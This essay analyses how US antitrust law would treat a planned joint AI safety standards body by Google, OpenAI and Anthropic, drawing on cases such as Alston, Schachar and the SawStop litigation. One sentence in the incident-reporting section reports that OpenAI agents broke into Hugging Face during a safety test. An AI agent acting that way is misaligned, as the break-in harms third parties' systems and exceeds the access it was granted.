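# Common AI safety standards and the antitrust law of standard setting

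## Safety standards and the basic rules of antitrust

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. In the United States, it forbids certain agreements among competitors, and a safety standard that an industry writes for itself is also an agreement among competitors. American courts have dealt with such standards for about a century, in industries as different as hardwood flooring and commercial refrigerators. In September 2026, news reports described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, to create their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

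A standard is a written specification or procedure meant for repeated use by many firms. It can specify how thick the insulation on a wire should be, or how a developer should test a model's usefulness to hackers before releasing it. A standards body is any organization that writes standards, whatever its legal status. Some 600 private ones operate in the United States, according to Hovenkamp's essay *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). Hovenkamp co-wrote an antitrust treatise that the Supreme Court often cites.

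### Why rivals write standards together

The people who know how a product fails mostly work for the companies that make it. Hovenkamp argues that legislatures are a poor substitute because too many interest groups shape a statute and lawmakers cannot respond quickly when the technology changes.

Common standards can also help buyers, who can compare models' results on the same test even if they cannot inspect how each model was trained. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, a study of European competition law, argue that shared incident reports and common safety benchmarks can benefit every developer, and that cooperation can build consumer trust. A common measure can even increase competition, because developers that all measure privacy protection in the same way can compete on it.

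The U.S. government views standards favorably. The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2025), a brief filed in a lawsuit between Disney and the patent owner InterDigital, describes collaborative standards as an integral part of modern markets. They make products cheaper to produce and more useful to buyers, and they spare an industry the expense of competition between incompatible formats. Most of these benefits come from compatibility, but a safety test does not make one company's model work with another's. An AI standards body would therefore have to justify itself mainly on grounds of expertise, information and trust.

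The people who meet to set a safety standard can also do harm by writing it so that a rival's product fails for reasons unrelated to safety. Hua and Belfield imagine developers agreeing on norms for withholding dangerous research, and the most influential companies skewing those norms against a competitor or newcomer. The line between dangerous and harmless research is vague, which makes such abuse easier.

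Companies can also agree not to outdo one another. The Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of this in a case about exhaust pollution, which ended in a settlement in 1969. Much of the suit concerned a 1953 agreement to research pollution controls jointly, according to the history website Pop History Dig. The government called the arrangement a conspiracy to hold the technology back, while the carmakers said they were cooperating to advance it. No judge in the government's case decided who was right, because the parties settled before any witness had testified, according to the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest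 of a later ruling, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

Citing the carmakers' case, Hovenkamp argues that a "naked" agreement among AI companies to restrain innovation, one with no joint product or other project behind it, is unlikely to work. Competitors would choose whatever amount of innovation earned them the most profit, which would almost certainly be much less than the public would want. Hovenkamp allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might lead courts to depart from their usual position.

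### The statutes and who can sue

The main American antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so courts have long read it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies to agreements between separate firms, and a standard that rivals write and adopt together will usually involve such an agreement. Section 2 covers monopolization, which a firm can commit alone. The plaintiff must show that the firm holds monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck.

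Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also bans unfair methods of competition. Courts have read that section to cover everything the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more, and only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act through civil suits and, against cartels, criminal prosecutions.

Private parties can sue too, and a standards body may face a greater risk from them than from the government. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a person or company that suffers a loss through an antitrust violation can recover three times that loss, known as treble damages, plus attorney's fees. A startup that proves it lost $10 million in sales to an unlawful standard would collect $30 million in damages. The Act also lets private parties seek an injunction to prevent a threatened loss, and plaintiffs relied on that provision against the carmakers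 in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

A company that loses money because of an antitrust violation can win damages only for *antitrust injury*, meaning a loss that flows from whatever makes the conduct unlawful. In *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled against bowling-center operators who complained that a large manufacturer had bought failing centers nearby and kept them open. The operators' lost profits did not qualify because they resulted from continued competition. By the same reasoning, a developer whose sales fall because an honest test showed its model to be easy to misuse has no claim, though it may have one if its competitors rigged the test.

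The plaintiff ordinarily has to show harm to competition as well as to itself. In its 2025 brief, the Justice Department described harm to competition as damage to the competitive process that hurts consumers through higher prices, lower output, less innovation or less choice. The department attached that brief to its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), filed in a suit between Samsung and Netlist, and repeated that high prices alone do not violate the law. Both lawsuits concern the licensing of patents that a standard makes hard to avoid, which has little bearing on safety tests. Neither brief binds a court, but they show how the government's antitrust lawyers currently approach standards.

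### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Under the *per se rule*, courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without inquiring into their actual effects. Price fixing is the classic example. Companies that fix prices cannot defend themselves by proving that the price was fair.

Judges are slow to add to this category. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), a case about benefits for college athletes, the Supreme Court explained that courts must first have considerable experience with a type of restraint and be able to predict with confidence that they would strike it down in all or almost all cases. Courts have nowhere near that much experience with joint safety tests for AI models.

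The Justice Department normally reviews joint standards under the rule of reason, the more searching form of antitrust review, but warns that this rule may not apply where a standard is merely cover for price fixing. If three AI developers adopted a common test for dangerous biological knowledge, a court would very probably examine the test's effects before condemning it. If they also agreed on what to charge for models that pass, that pricing agreement would fall under the per se rule, even if the test itself was good.

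### The rule of reason, step by step

The *rule of reason* weighs an agreement's actual harm to competition against its competitive benefits. Often there is no harm to weigh, because the companies lack *market power*, the ability to raise prices or exclude competition profitably. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court cited the example of a joint venture of moving companies that held about 6 percent of its market. If those companies had cut back their services, the firms with the other 94 percent would have taken over the business. Courts can approve an arrangement like that after a "quick look", and they can also reject an obviously harmful one that way.

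Hovenkamp writes that a standards body covering an entire industry typically meets the market-power requirement. But whether a body covers the whole industry is partly a question of fact because, as the Justice Department pointed out, a standard may have to compete with other standards or with products that follow none.

When a court does need a full inquiry, the burden of proof shifts back and forth between the two sides, as it did in *Alston*. The defendant was the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which regulates American college sports and began mainly as a standard-setting body. It grew out of a meeting that President Theodore Roosevelt called over the violence of college football, which killed 18 people in 1905. By the time of the lawsuit it had about 1,100 member schools, and it limited what they could give their athletes.

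**The plaintiff shows harm.** The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect. According to a brief by professors that the Supreme Court cited, courts had decided 90 percent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 (809 of 897) on the ground that the plaintiff failed to show such an effect. The athletes suing the NCAA did show one. Elite college players had nowhere else to sell their services, and the trial judge found that without the limits, schools would have competed harder for them and paid them more. The NCAA did not seriously dispute this.

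**The defendant offers a justification.** The burden then shifts to the defendant, who must show that the restraint also helps competition. The NCAA argued that amateur sport is a distinct product, so its limits on pay gave fans more choice. Its evidence was weak, because its economist had not studied any standard measure of consumer demand and had instead interviewed people the defense lawyers chose. The judge still accepted part of the argument, agreeing that unlimited payments unrelated to education might blur the difference between college and professional sport and drive some fans away.

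**The plaintiff points to a milder rule.** The burden now returns to the plaintiff, who must show that a substantially less restrictive rule would bring the same benefit. The athletes showed this only for the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, tutoring and paid internships. People would not mistake these benefits for a professional athlete's salary, so the NCAA could keep college sport distinct without limiting them. The judge struck down those limits and left the others in place. The Supreme Court reviewed only the decision to strike down those limits, and unanimously upheld it. It added that a defendant need not choose the least restrictive rule possible, since a skilled lawyer can nearly always think of a slightly milder one.

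Justification is the hard part of defending a safety standard, because the defendant has to show a benefit to competition, and an appeal to public safety is not enough by itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court relied on that decision again in *Alston*, and said that an industry that thinks its circumstances deserve an exemption should ask Congress.

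An AI standards body could therefore not defend a restraint by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, even if that were true. It could argue that a common test gives customers information they could not get on their own, or that it persuades hesitant customers to buy. A test that leaves each developer free to set its own prices and exceed the required level of safety is much easier to defend than the engineers' rule, which suppressed bidding itself.

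### How the courts' attitude changed

Hovenkamp dates the first approval of industry standards to the Supreme Court's *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. v. United States* (1925), but the opinion mentions product standardization only in passing, among admittedly beneficial activities that the government had not challenged. The case suggests that standards caused little concern in 1925, but it is weaker evidence of a rule about them. The dispute was over shared statistics. Twenty-two flooring companies, which by the government's estimate made 70 percent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring, pooled figures on average costs, freight rates and past sales through their trade association. The government argued that this would inevitably restrain price competition. The Court found no agreement on prices or production, noted that trade journals published the statistics for customers to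 read, and reversed the injunction that the government had won.

By the 1960s the Supreme Court had come to view private safety standards with what Hovenkamp calls extreme suspicion, and it applied something close to a per se rule. Hovenkamp's example is *Radiant Burners* (1961), a case about a seal of approval for gas burners.

Courts have since become more tolerant and now judge genuine standard setting under the rule of reason. Hovenkamp cites *Eliason*, an appeals court decision that upheld construction standards for commercial refrigerators, for the modern approach. Under its test, a manufacturer challenging a standard must show that the standards body discriminated against it in favor of its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Reasonable standard-setting processes nearly always survive antitrust challenges.

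Antitrust law's tolerance of private standard setting depends on how the standards body makes its decisions. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed antitrust liability after competitors used an engineering society to discredit a rival's safety device with false statements. *Allied Tube* (1988) involved steel conduit makers who had organized a vote against plastic conduit. The Court said in that case that private standards can have benefits when procedures keep members' economic interests from biasing the result. The Justice Department quoted that condition in its 2025 brief.

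A favorable ruling may not last, either. The NCAA had relied on a 1984 opinion in which the Supreme Court praised its amateur tradition. In *Alston*, the Court called that praise a passing comment and said that the legal analysis may change when market realities change. It noted that annual television rights to the main college basketball tournament had risen from $16 million to about $1.1 billion since the earlier opinion.

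## Who writes safety standards for frontier AI

How antitrust law would treat SAFA depends on who votes in it, who may join, what its standards require and what happens to a company that ignores them. The companies have not yet settled several of these points, and most public information about SAFA comes from news reports citing unnamed people. SAFA would write standards for *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Other organizations already test such models or write standards for AI companies, with quite different rules about who takes part.

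### How the plan came about

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier version gave the government 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

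Six weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a standing organization for this work. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he predicted that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. He modeled the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped that it could start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) explains that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development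 if the tests uncovered major risks. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for top engineers and a great deal of computing power.

Rivals including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis' idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all favored outside testing before release, and bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models they considered too dangerous.

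At this stage the companies wanted the federal government to oversee the new body. The White House drafted a second executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A more detailed Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

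In mid-September the technology news outlet The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies were already in talks. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed people described the plans for SAFA to The Information for a second article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24. They gave its tentative name, its planned launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, the decision to go ahead without government oversight, and the details of what it would do.

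### What SAFA would do, and for whom

SAFA's first reported task is to support testing by outsiders before a model's release. It would also set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and work out what AI companies' existing safety promises should mean in practice. For example, SAFA might tell a company that has promised to "test for dangerous capabilities" which tests to run and when.

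The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* that the standards would be voluntary. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, but it is not known whether SAFA could penalize anyone. A company could be free to ignore SAFA, or it could join voluntarily and then face penalties under the membership rules.

The working group was also still debating whether SAFA should run safety tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this work. 李 reports that some members doubted CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more tests to its program. Nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

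Membership is undecided too. SAFA would set the criteria for which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. The people who spoke to The Information expected the first round of evaluations to leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their models could come under SAFA's standards later if the models became capable enough. The reports leave open whether a company left out of the first evaluations could still join SAFA, vote, and help write standards that might later apply to its own models.

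Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers in particular will have little say in it. On September 13, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who may write them.

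The candidates for SAFA's top posts mostly come from outside the three companies. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached some of these people. An outside chief executive would give SAFA some independence from its founders, but how much would depend on who appoints the board and who funds SAFA.

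### Developments since September

No public report of a launch had appeared by December 6, 2026, but the companies' target date had not yet passed. On September 29, the White House published an accord on AI safety signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The signatories include the two companies whose leaders had opposed the draft order. The accord calls for internal controls and independent audits, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

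The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines and names SpaceX in place of xAI. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

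Each company can write its own version of these internal standards, so they are not common standards. The audits are closer to the work SAFA is meant to do. Even if SAFA launches on schedule, the companies will probably hire their first auditors before it decides what qualifications an auditor needs. SAFA might then approve auditors that its founders had already chosen.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December several developers, including the three behind SAFA, also signed ten principles for responsible AI development drafted by a British foundation. The principles call for a "human-centred approach", among other things, but an auditor would need something much more specific to check.

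### Other bodies that test AI or write standards

The existing organization most similar to SAFA is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models and meet the Forum's criteria can join, and representatives of the members sit on its board. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also publishes technical reports and short papers that describe good practice on subjects such as testing for dangerous biological knowledge, but it does not certify anyone who follows them. SAFA's planners want an organization that can take part directly in testing. A skeptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding yet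 another institution.

CAISI is a government office, so companies do not vote in it. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, it began as the US AI Safety Institute and tests models under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests cover hacking, a few other capabilities with both civilian and military uses, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI has no legal power to make a developer submit a model. Trump's June order gave it no role, as Axios' *AI+ Government* points out, though the order dealt with the kind of testing CAISI does.

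International standards take longer to develop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It tells an organization how to manage its AI work by setting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, checking the results and correcting what went wrong. Companies take part through their national standards bodies, and each country has one vote, so no company has its own vote, whatever its size. A company can hire a private certifier to audit it against the standard. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those certifiers, as the AI Governance Handbook notes. SAFA would do something similar for people who audit frontier developers.

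ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organizations of any size that make or use AI, and a company can be certified without passing any particular test of what its models can do. Work on a more specialized standard began in the United States in 2026. INCITS, a standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is to develop a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, including cyberattacks and biological threats. ANSI announced the work in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. SAFA's founders could therefore pursue at least some of their aims through this existing committee, though they would have to share control of the result.

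| Body | Who votes | Who may join | What it writes | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided; standards reportedly voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, through the board | Frontier developers that meet its criteria | Technical reports and recommended practices | Nobody |
| CAISI | Nobody; government officials decide | Nobody; developers can sign testing agreements | Test methods and guidance | Nobody; it cannot compel testing |
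| ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC 42001) | National standards bodies, one vote per country | Experts, through their national body | Requirements for managing AI | Private certifiers, for companies that want a certificate |
| INCITS (frontier AI project) | Committee members | Industry, government, academia and civil society | A framework for managing frontier AI risks | Nobody; use is voluntary |

### What the standards are about

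"AI safety standard" can mean several things. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) found considerable ambiguity about what to standardize for advanced AI, when to do it and who should be responsible. Most existing and proposed standards concern one or more of five subjects.

The first is test methods. The June order directs federal agencies to develop benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) that measure how well a model can hack. A useful standard has to specify details such as how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and whether the testers switch off its safeguards. Two laboratories that handle these details differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

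A test result means little until someone sets a threshold for unacceptable danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links certain capabilities to extra precautions, but each company chose its own thresholds. A common threshold might require extra safeguards for any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. SAFA's definition of a frontier model would be a different kind of threshold.

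Other standards protect a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. In 2024, the research organization RAND proposed five levels of security for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, so they cannot meet a standard that requires secrecy, however carefully they test their models.

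Rules for incident reports specify which events a developer must disclose, how soon and to whom. In one safety test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Under a common rule, other developers might learn of such an event in time to check their own systems. Its drafters would have to decide whether a break-in during a test counts, and whether the report goes to competitors, the government or the public.

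Finally, a standard can set conditions for release. Hassabis's 30-day review is a mild condition because it would be voluntary for developers. Congress is considering stricter conditions in three bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a license before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models against government standards. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both it and the MONITOR Act rely on independent organizations to check the models.

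## When a common standard becomes an agreement among competitors

*SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015), a Fourth Circuit appeals court decision about table saws, explains that a plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove both an agreement between separate firms and an unreasonable restraint of trade. Many complaints about standards fail because the plaintiff cannot prove both.

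Suppose that SAFA writes a test for biological misuse. Volunteers with no laboratory training try to plan the production of a dangerous virus, some with a model's help and some with only a search engine, and experts grade the plans. SAFA recommends that developers run this test before they release a model. Four things could happen next:

1. SAFA publishes its recommendation and does nothing more.
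2. Each developer decides on its own to run the test.
3. The developers promise one another to run it.
4. The developers, or companies they depend on, punish anyone who skips it.

The same test applies each time, but the legal risk is small in the first two situations and can be severe in the last.

### Advice that binds nobody

Members of a standards body usually discuss a recommendation and vote on it, so they may well have acted together, but that does not mean they have restrained anyone. The leading case is *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), about radial keratotomy, an operation that corrects nearsightedness with tiny cuts in the cornea. In 1980 the Academy, a professional association of eye doctors, called the operation "experimental" and urged patients, doctors and hospitals to be cautious until there was more research. Eight ophthalmologists sued, blaming a conspiracy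 for the fall in demand. They lost before a jury and again on appeal.

Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit wrote that "there can be no restraint of trade without a restraint." The Academy had not forbidden its members to perform the operation or disciplined those who did. It also had not induced hospitals to keep the surgeons out or insurers to refuse payment. The surgeons could still operate and tell patients that the Academy was wrong. Easterbrook added that antitrust law does not require competitors to praise each other's products, and that the remedy for a mistaken opinion is more debate.

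On this reasoning, the court did not have to decide whether the operation was experimental, which doctors were still debating years after the Academy's statement. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that many eye specialists considered the operation unproven, even as it became one of the most heavily promoted developments in medicine, at up to $3,000 per eye. Calling the operation experimental could also cost patients and surgeons money. In a Department of Defense (1985) case, a hearing officer recommended that a government health plan refuse to pay for it because the plan's own regulation excluded experimental procedures. An insurer that makes such a decision for itself is not part of a conspiracy, even if it has read the same research as the Academy.

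*Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) applied similar reasoning to an industrial trade association. The plaintiff made a new kind of sucker rod, the steel rod that connects an oil well's underground pump to the machinery above it, and complained that the Institute had held back certification. The Fifth Circuit ruled that a trade association does not automatically violate Section 1 by failing to rate a product favorably, as long as it does not constrain anyone to follow its opinion. The court accepted that standards bodies make mistakes, and held that a mistake creates no liability without some sign that the process was "merely a ploy to obscure a conspiracy against competing producers". Otherwise, judges would have to hear appeals on technical questions they are poorly equipped to answer, and the threat of treble damages would discourage people from writing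 useful standards.

In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), the plaintiff sold couplings for joining cast-iron drain pipes. A pipe makers' institute had adopted a specification for a different coupling. Stephen Breyer, an appeals judge who later joined the Supreme Court, ruled for the institute. He thought a shared specification could save buyers money and help them know what they were getting. A plaintiff would ordinarily have to show that the defendants had kept its product out of the market through "unfair, or improper practices or procedures". Breyer saw nothing improper in letting interested companies make proposals, argue for them and vote, since the people who certify products may need to hear from all of them.

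These decisions protect honest advice to people who are free to ignore it, but they don't protect false statements like those in *Hydrolevel*. Even a plaintiff who can prove deception usually has to show that it closed off a market, according to an earlier decision that the Fourth Circuit quotes.

It can be harder to tell whether buyers are free to ignore advice. A hospital chain's lawyers might reject any model that has not been through SAFA's test, and a startup could lose the whole hospital market that way. If each hospital decided by itself, the startup would probably have no case under *Schachar*. It would have a much better case if SAFA's founders had persuaded the hospitals to promise each other to buy only tested models.

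The same question applies to insurers, which Hovenkamp notes often belong to standards bodies and sometimes refuse to cover products that do not meet the standards. An insurer may decide for itself which risks to take, but if several insurers agreed at a SAFA meeting not to cover untested models, they would be taking part in a *group boycott*, an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with another firm, or to deal with it only on set terms.

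### Companies that follow the advice separately

An agreement requires a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", a Supreme Court phrase that the Fourth Circuit repeats. Watching competitors and copying them, which lawyers call *conscious parallelism*, does not amount to an agreement. If five developers all started running SAFA's test within two months of each other, an outsider might suspect a deal, but the timing alone would not establish an agreement.

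The Supreme Court applied this principle to what a complaint must allege in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, relying mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out. The Court threw out the suit because each company could sensibly have made that choice alone.

AI developers could have many reasons of their own to run the test. One may fear lawsuits if a criminal misuses its model, and another may have customers who ask for the results. Using SAFA's test may also be cheaper than designing a new one.

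A plaintiff therefore has to add other facts that point toward an agreement, which courts call *plus factors*. In the table-saw case, the Fourth Circuit considered a shared motive, private meetings and calls, a market with few major sellers, efforts at concealment, and sudden unexplained changes of course. It looked at these facts together, because a meeting that seems innocent by itself may look different if every company that attended changed its plans the following week. Courts also ask whether a company did something that made business sense only if its competitors did the same. For a leading developer, postponing a profitable release would be more suspicious than adopting an inexpensive test.

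The plaintiff needs stronger evidence as the case goes on. The complaint only has to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Once both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, which would end the case without a trial. The plaintiff must then produce evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. At trial, the plaintiff must prove that an agreement more likely than not existed and that each defendant took part in it.

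Companies can be found to have made an agreement even if they did not all act at the same time or in the same way. The Fourth Circuit later cited its 1979 decision upholding nine criminal convictions for fixing real estate commissions. Some of those brokers had waited months before raising their commissions, and others charged the higher rate only when they could get it.

Competitors can form an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater manager sent film distributors a letter demanding restrictions on cheap cinemas. The letter named all its recipients, so each distributor could see that the plan depended on the others. They adopted most of the restrictions, and the Supreme Court held that accepting an invitation to join such a plan was enough for an agreement. An AI developer that announces "we will run this test if our competitors do"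 takes a similar risk, because the competitors' replies may look like acceptances. It would be safer to announce that it will run the test whatever its competitors do.

### The table-saw case

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a safety system for table saws in 1999. When the blade touches a person's skin, the system stops and retracts it, leaving only a small nick. Gass's company, SawStop, offered licenses to the big manufacturers for about 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price. Several were interested, and Ryobi reached a preliminary agreement, but by June 2002 the talks had collapsed. SawStop sued in 2014, alleging three conspiracies.

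The first was a group boycott. According to SawStop, the manufacturers held a separate meeting during their trade association's annual gathering in October 2001. They allegedly decided that all would adopt the technology or none would, and then settled on none. They feared that if one big company sold safer saws, injured customers of the others could argue in court that ordinary saws were needlessly dangerous.

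The other two alleged conspiracies concerned Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organization whose safety standards are widely used for table saws. Gass had asked UL to require the technology on every saw, and a UL panel had rejected the proposal. SawStop claimed the manufacturers controlled the panel and had voted as a bloc. It also claimed they had used UL to impose pointless requirements for other safety parts, including blade guards, to raise SawStop's costs.

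A trial judge dismissed the whole suit. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to revive the boycott claim against some of the manufacturers, but it upheld the dismissal of both claims about standards.

The boycott claim survived because SawStop's allegations were detailed. SawStop gave the date and place of the meeting, named at least six people who attended, and described a majority vote. It alleged a shared motive and an agreement not to "leave a paper trail", and said that the defendants controlled 85 percent of the market. The manufacturers argued that they had ended their negotiations at different times and in different ways. The court replied that companies hiding a boycott would have good reason to vary when and how they ended negotiations.

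SawStop had little except the votes to support its UL claims. A manufacturer could vote against an expensive requirement for its own reasons, and SawStop did not allege that anyone had broken UL's normal procedures. The court also doubted that the votes had done the kind of harm antitrust law addresses. UL had not kept SawStop's technology off the market. SawStop had been selling its saws since 2004, and apparently it could still sell them with UL's seal. Any extra cost of the new requirements fell on every manufacturer that wanted its saws to comply.

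SAFA's members could therefore vote down a startup's proposal to make its screening software part of the biological test, even if all of them would have had to pay for it. If they also agreed in the hallway that none of them would license the software, they would face a much greater antitrust risk.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who dissented on the boycott claim, accused the majority of making "mere communication the touchstone of liability". He thought companies in a modern economy need to talk to each other, and that the ruling would make trade association meetings dangerous. Judge James Wynn answered that SawStop had alleged a secret agreement, not just a meeting. Wynn was right about the complaint, but Wilkinson's worry still matters in practice for a standards body. The majority itself acknowledged that the cost of exchanging evidence can push companies to settle even when the case against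 them has no merit.

SawStop lost in the end because it had sued too late. A private plaintiff usually has four years from its injury to sue, and SawStop had been injured by 2002. It argued that the manufacturers had concealed their agreement until 2010, when a former Ryobi engineer testified about the 2001 vote in another trial. The Fourth Circuit held in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) that SawStop had known enough by 2003 at the latest for the four years to start running. Gass had accused the manufacturers of collusion in a newspaper interview in 2004, and a law firm had warned the company about the deadline in 2006.

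The evidence showed that members of the trade association voted in 2001 to pool their test data and work on a rival finger-sensing system. But no court decided whether they had also agreed to boycott SawStop, or whether such a boycott would have been illegal per se. Federal regulators separately considered requiring finger-sensing technology on all table saws.

An AI startup could make SawStop's mistake. If it loses business and publicly blames a cartel, it will struggle to argue years later that it did not know what was happening.

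### Promises to follow a standard

If the developers sign a contract to run SAFA's test before every release and publish the results, the contract itself proves the agreement, so plus factors are unnecessary. The dispute is then over whether the agreement unreasonably restrains trade.

A promise like this would have a good chance of being upheld under the rule of reason. Testing would cost money and might delay some models by a few weeks, but each developer could still decide for itself what to charge and what to release.

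A promise not to release a model that fails the test is riskier. Hovenkamp argues that members of a standards body may agree not to use or deploy a product that has been identified as unsafe. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, however, points out that an agreement among competitors not to make certain products is usually illegal per se. It suggests a narrower route through the "learned professions", such as medicine and engineering, because courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional rules they would otherwise have condemned outright. An association of AI engineers might therefore be able to forbid its members to build unsafe AI.

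The paper says only that there is a reasonable argument for this, not that the rule would survive. SAFA would also be a poor fit, because the professional rules in question come from bodies like the American Medical Association and must not directly affect prices or output. SAFA's founders are companies, and a promise not to release models would directly reduce what they sell.

Hovenkamp's position looks strongest when the test has a published threshold, people who do not work for the developers apply it, and a company whose model fails can fix it and try again. It looks much weaker if the developers meet after each test to decide whose model may go on sale, because they could then delay a competitor's release to protect their own products.

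Companies can also agree on who may test their products. In 2018 the testing company NSS Labs accused Symantec and other makers of security software of conspiring to refuse tests that did not follow their common standard.

### Punishing those who do not comply

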